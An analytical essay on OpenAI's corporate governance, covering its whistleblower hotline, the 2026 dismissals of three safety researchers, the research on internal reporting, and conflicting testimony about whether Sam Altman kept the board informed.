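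People often go to a regulator first when they distrust their employer. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) examines lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the US government. Only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally first, and internal reporting was less common at companies with weaker governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. OpenAI's whistleblowers had a simpler reason to go to the SEC, because their complaint was partly about restrictions on talking to the SEC. The complaint is therefore only weak evidence that they distrusted the hotline.

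Members of Congress then asked about the reporting channels:

- On 22 July five senators asked to whom the channels report, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024).
- On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had agreed.
- On 8 August Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one.

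The October 2024 policy partly answers the first question and makes clear that staff may go to government agencies. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on the hotline's use, so the question about reports reaching the board is still unanswered more than two years later.

### Employees who went to directors themselves

Staff can also approach a director directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he shared a memo about the company's security with board members. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the dispute, recounts his claim that OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than just warned. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information in a different document that he shared with outside researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* also gives leaking as the reason.

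If Aschenbrenner is right, directors received a warning that management had not selected for them, and OpenAI fired him for sending it. Only one side's account of the conversation is public, though, and an employee can both raise a valid concern and break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI's later policies don't include directors among the people who receive reports, so it is unclear how far the company's ban on retaliation protects an employee who goes straight to one.

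### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside organisations that studied the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's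 commitment to safety*).

The researchers give different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Communicating with METR was part of his job. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any company secrets. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it. She says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

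Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her request to IT and her message to the executive should both have left records. The other two cases depend more on what OpenAI's rules allowed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing those rules during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak could therefore have acted in good faith and still done something OpenAI considered a violation.

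The Raising Concerns Policy offers little protection to employees working with METR. It protects staff who report to outside authorities, such as regulators, the police and Congress, but METR is a private nonprofit. The policy also counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so these employees have to rely on management's view of what it has authorised.

This matters to directors because they can also get information from outside evaluators. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out that OpenAI fired Korbak two days after Brockman signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch, who also leads AIWI, sees the dismissals as proof that AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since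 OpenAI says the violations extended beyond the work with METR. But if staff become afraid to answer an evaluator's questions, its reports will be less useful to their readers, including the board.

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies at OpenAI. Their concerns therefore reached directors, but only after the company had fired the researchers, and in a letter published online. The letter does not mention the Integrity Line. Balesni had earlier contact with directors while working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable by humans. According to the letter, he did this work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". This is good evidence that at least one safety researcher could talk to directors without using the hotline.

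The letter and later press reports do not show whether the directors knew about the dismissals in advance. A committee could still ask a law firm to examine the evidence and publish a short conclusion, much as the Special Committee did after Altman's firing. This would also be fair to OpenAI, which may have good reasons for not discussing former employees in public.

The dismissals can discourage staff from reporting concerns to directors, even if OpenAI was right about every violation. The researchers' former colleagues have not seen the evidence, and some may decide it is safer to say nothing. Directors would have no direct way of knowing about concerns that staff chose not to report.

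### What the number of reports can show

If OpenAI published the number of hotline reports, the best-known research suggests that a high number would more likely be a good sign than a cause for alarm. Stubben and Welch (2018) obtained 1.2 million anonymised records from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems to employers. They measured how many reports employees filed, how much information the reports contained and how often managers looked at them.

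The 2018 version of their study covered more than 900 US public companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies that used their systems one standard deviation more than others had better legal records:

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total paid in settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
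| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

Heavier use of the internal system was not associated with more reports to regulators. The version published in 2020 also linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

The number of hotline reports is hard to interpret on its own. If one company has 100 problems and its employees report 10% of them, it gets 10 reports. If another has 40 problems and its employees report half, it gets 20, twice as many despite having fewer problems. Outsiders see only the reports, so they can't tell whether a rise means there are more problems or employees trust the hotline more.

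Stubben and Welch's results fit the idea that reports help managers fix problems early, but do not prove it. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The study also measured the reports that managers received, so it does not show how many reached the board. Lawsuits are a poor measure of the risks at OpenAI because a dangerous model might not lead to a lawsuit until long after its release.

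Stubben and Welch also found that companies use their hotlines less when they are growing fast or when their managers have more power relative to shareholders. OpenAI has grown very fast and has no outside shareholders who can replace the nonprofit's directors. A low number of reports would therefore be unsurprising and should not reassure directors.

There is little systematic evidence about what AI company staff think of these channels. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One interviewee thought using it was more likely to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" than outright dismissal. People who agree to talk to campaigners may be unusually dissatisfied, so these interviews do not show how common such fears are.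 AIWI and Coventry University have developed a survey of staff at the leading AI companies. AIWI says it will publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

AIWI also looked at six publicly named AI whistleblowers and found that they had used internal channels before going outside the company. This is some evidence that AI staff don't rush to the press. It doesn't show how often internal channels fail, because concerns that a company resolves quietly rarely become public cases.

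OpenAI's directors could learn much more from the hotline's records than outsiders can. The number of reports about senior executives and the number that Compliance closed without telling a committee matter more to them than the total. They could also read a random sample of the closed reports each quarter, with names removed. If the sample included a serious warning that had never reached them, they would know that staff were speaking up and that the problem was how Compliance chose which reports to pass on.

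## What past and present directors say about the information they received

OpenAI's former directors say that Altman kept them badly informed, and its current chair says that Altman has been open with the board. Both can be right, because they are describing different boards. Toner and McCauley left in November 2023 and can't observe what their successors are told, while the current directors may not know if information is being kept from them.

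### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* on 26 May 2024, eleven weeks after the board had endorsed Altman and announced its new measures. They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI, but "unfortunately it didn't work." They concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, and that governments should start regulating AI companies now. Business Insider reported that they also stood by their decision to remove Altman. In their view, his long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety rules.

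Their argument would still matter even if the March 2024 measures worked perfectly. A board that knows everything about a risky launch may approve it anyway because a delay would cost too much. In November 2023 the directors acted on what they knew, and most of them soon lost their seats, which better briefing papers alone would not have prevented.

But the complaints about missing information are only loosely connected to profit. The head of a charity with no investors could also fail to tell the board about a minor product or a fund held in his own name. The former directors' experience is therefore at least as good an argument for strict rules on what management must tell the board as it is for government regulation.

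Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May. They rejected the former directors' account and said both women had given ample input to the WilmerHale review. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined. They also repeated WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not cause the firing.

They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact with the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

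That is weak evidence that the March 2024 measures worked, because the six months began in late November 2023, about 100 days before the board announced them. If Altman was equally open throughout, the new rules can't be the reason. He also had a strong reason to be frank with Taylor and Summers for most of those 100 days, because they were in charge of the inquiry into his firing and would decide whether he kept his job.

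The exit agreements, whose terms Vox had revealed earlier that month, are one test of the claim. If Altman had been forthcoming on all relevant issues, the directors should have known the terms before the public did. Either they knew and left the terms in place, or he hadn't told them, perhaps because he didn't know the details himself. Neither possibility is very reassuring about the information reaching the board.

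Taylor and Summers defended the ChatGPT launch much as Altman did in Geneva that day, and their defence doesn't contradict Toner's account of the launch. Their reply may weakly suggest that the unpublished guidelines didn't require management to tell directors about every launch, including research previews. If the guidelines had required this, Taylor and Summers could have said so in answer to Toner. Describing that one rule would have revealed very little, even if they wanted to keep the guidelines confidential.

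### Bret Taylor's statements and testimony

In his best-known remark from 8 March 2024, Taylor said "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). If he was speaking for the whole interim board, the unanimity is significant because D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. Taylor did not explain in that remark what the new guidelines would require Altman and Brockman to tell the board.

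Taylor gave a fuller account of Altman in May 2026, when OpenAI called him as its first witness in the Musk trial. "He's been forthright with me and the other board members," he said, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He added that Altman had grown OpenAI more than he expected.

Taylor's testimony is better evidence than the article in The Economist, because he was under oath and had been a director for almost two and a half years. The Wall Street Journal had also reported on Helion and Stoke Space the month before, so he could compare its reports with what Altman had told him. If those reports had surprised him, praising Altman's openness in court would have been risky.

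The reports of Taylor's testimony do not mention anyone asking when he first heard about the approach to Stoke or the proposal to invest $500 million in Helion. A date would have been far more useful than a general opinion of Altman's character. If Taylor heard about Stoke in the summer of 2025, when Altman approached the company, that would suggest directors learn of conflicts early, but if he first read about it in the newspaper, it would be hard to defend calling Altman "forthright".

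Taylor was more specific about the Reddit deal. He testified that Altman had recused himself from approving it but had joined the talks to help "bring down the temperature" when they began to turn into a legal dispute. This supports Altman's account of his recusal and his reason for taking part. It is less clear whether Taylor also confirmed that the board had asked Altman beforehand to join the talks. If the directors learned of his role only afterwards, they were not really supervising it.

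Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, recorded Taylor's remarks on other subjects, including OpenAI's lack of profits and the nonprofit's spending on Alzheimer's research. Her notes contain nothing about board briefings, committees or the governance guidelines. That doesn't show the measures are unimportant, because the jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, and neither side had much reason to ask how many days before a meeting directors receive their papers.

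Taylor did describe one major decision by the nonprofit's board. In February 2025, a group led by Musk's company xAI made a formal offer to take over OpenAI (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). According to Lopatto, the directors rejected it because they did not think one person should control the mission. This is a poor test of whether management keeps directors informed, since the bidders themselves wanted the board to know about the offer.

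Taylor also has an interest in saying that Altman kept him informed. He chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). If he told a jury that Altman had withheld information from him, he would be admitting that his own oversight had failed. His company, Sierra, also benefits from good relations with OpenAI. None of this suggests that he lied, but people in his position tend to give a colleague the benefit of the doubt.

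Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, also objected that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had been instrumental in choosing the current board. Nadella testified that Microsoft had suggested 14 people and that only Desmond-Hellmann ever joined. If that is correct, Microsoft had less influence over the membership than Toberoff implied. Altman's conditions for returning are a better reason to doubt that these directors press him hard for information.

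### Former executives and the New Yorker investigation

Musk's lawyer Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman was not trustworthy, according to Hairsine. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, Bloomberg Government reported.

These seven observations are probably not independent. Sutskever testified that he and others at OpenAI had prepared a document listing incidents involving Altman. People who helped write the document, or read it before the firing, would naturally remember many of the same events in the same way. Their agreement is still evidence, but weaker than if seven people had reached the same view separately.

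Sutskever is one of the more credible critics because he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and could have lost money by damaging Altman, its chief executive, shortly before a share sale. At one point he also testified against his own earlier judgement, since he had voted to bring Altman back and said he regretted the firing.

Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and spent months collecting evidence before the board acted. His account shows how slowly a warning can reach outside directors even when a fellow director works inside the company, and today's outside directors have no colleague in his position.

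McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," The Mendocino Voice reported. She added that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. If that was true, the directors' usual right to speak to managers would have helped less than it seems, because several managers might have given them the same misleading account. They would have needed documents, or someone who did not work for Altman.

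Molo pointed to a related weakness in the current structure. Altman is chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company it supervises, so Molo asked whether Altman could fire himself. Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." The board can still fire him, but if the nonprofit hires staff to check the company's reports for its directors, those staff may end up working for him too.

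The best-known recent investigation of Altman also concerns mostly the earlier period. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the competitor Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Memos written at the time are better evidence than court testimony given years later. But Amodei had left by 2021, and Sutskever gathered his evidence before the firing, so their memos are not evidence of what Altman has told the board since March 2024.

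Fewer insiders have described the later board, and their accounts differ. Kolter testified that his committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed, so it must have heard about some problems in time to act. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 had earlier discussed his work with directors, but the three still chose to publish their concerns in an open letter.

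D'Angelo and Summers could say much more. D'Angelo is the only outside director who served both before the firing and after March 2024, so he could compare what Altman told each board. He does not appear to have done so publicly. Summers saw two years of the new board's work before he resigned in November 2025 over his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). He no longer has a board seat to lose, but he has said publicly that Altman was forthcoming and might not want to retract that.

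### Why directors may not notice what is missing

Suppose a chief executive tells one board 9 of the 10 things it ought to know, and tells another board 9 of 30. Directors on both boards hear nine things, and both groups may honestly call him forthcoming. The second group will notice the difference only if the other 21 come out some other way. OpenAI's old board found out about ChatGPT that way because a product launch is public, but a weak safety test or an abandoned deal may never come out.

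An honest director's praise is better evidence when she has a second source of information. Kolter can question safety staff, so he might notice if a briefing left something out. A director who hears mainly from Altman can judge whether he answers questions politely and promptly, but she can't tell whether she is asking the right questions.

If Altman has become more open, it may be because the new rules require it, because he learned from being fired, or because he trusts these directors more, as Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards would predict. Openness based on trust could disappear the first time the board seriously opposes him, while openness required by rules is more likely to last.

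### Records that would settle the disagreement

Dates and documents would answer most of the questions that directors' opinions leave open. The trial showed how much such material can reveal: KTVU reported that Brockman's private journal, text messages and emails gave the public an inside view of the founders' disputes. The most useful records about the board would be these:

| Record | What to compare it with | What it would show |
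|---|---|---|
| Board minutes and messages to directors from autumn 2022 | The launch date of ChatGPT | Whether anyone told the old board in advance |
| Altman's messages to directors about GPT-4 Turbo | The Deployment Safety Board's rules at the time | Whether he was right that the model needed no review |
| Briefing papers for each release since March 2024 | The release dates and the testers' own reports | Whether directors hear early enough, and what management leaves out |
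| Executives' yearly disclosure forms | The investments revealed at the trial and in the press | Whether they declared every stake, and when |
| Audit committee minutes on Helion | The staff's analysis of the $500 million proposal | Who rejected it, and whether directors saw the staff's doubts |
| Messages to the Safety and Security Committee in June and July 2026 | The monitoring alert of 27 June | When directors first heard about the problem that led to the Hugging Face incident |

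Minutes alone would not be enough, because they are often short and don't show what a presenter left out. An investigator would need to compare the testers' report with the summary directors received and look for findings that were omitted or softened.

WilmerHale has probably collected some of this evidence, and its findings may well cover the first two rows of the table. The board could publish what the firm concluded about Altman's statements to directors without releasing the documents. That would do more to resolve the dispute with Toner and McCauley than another assurance that he has been forthcoming since they left.
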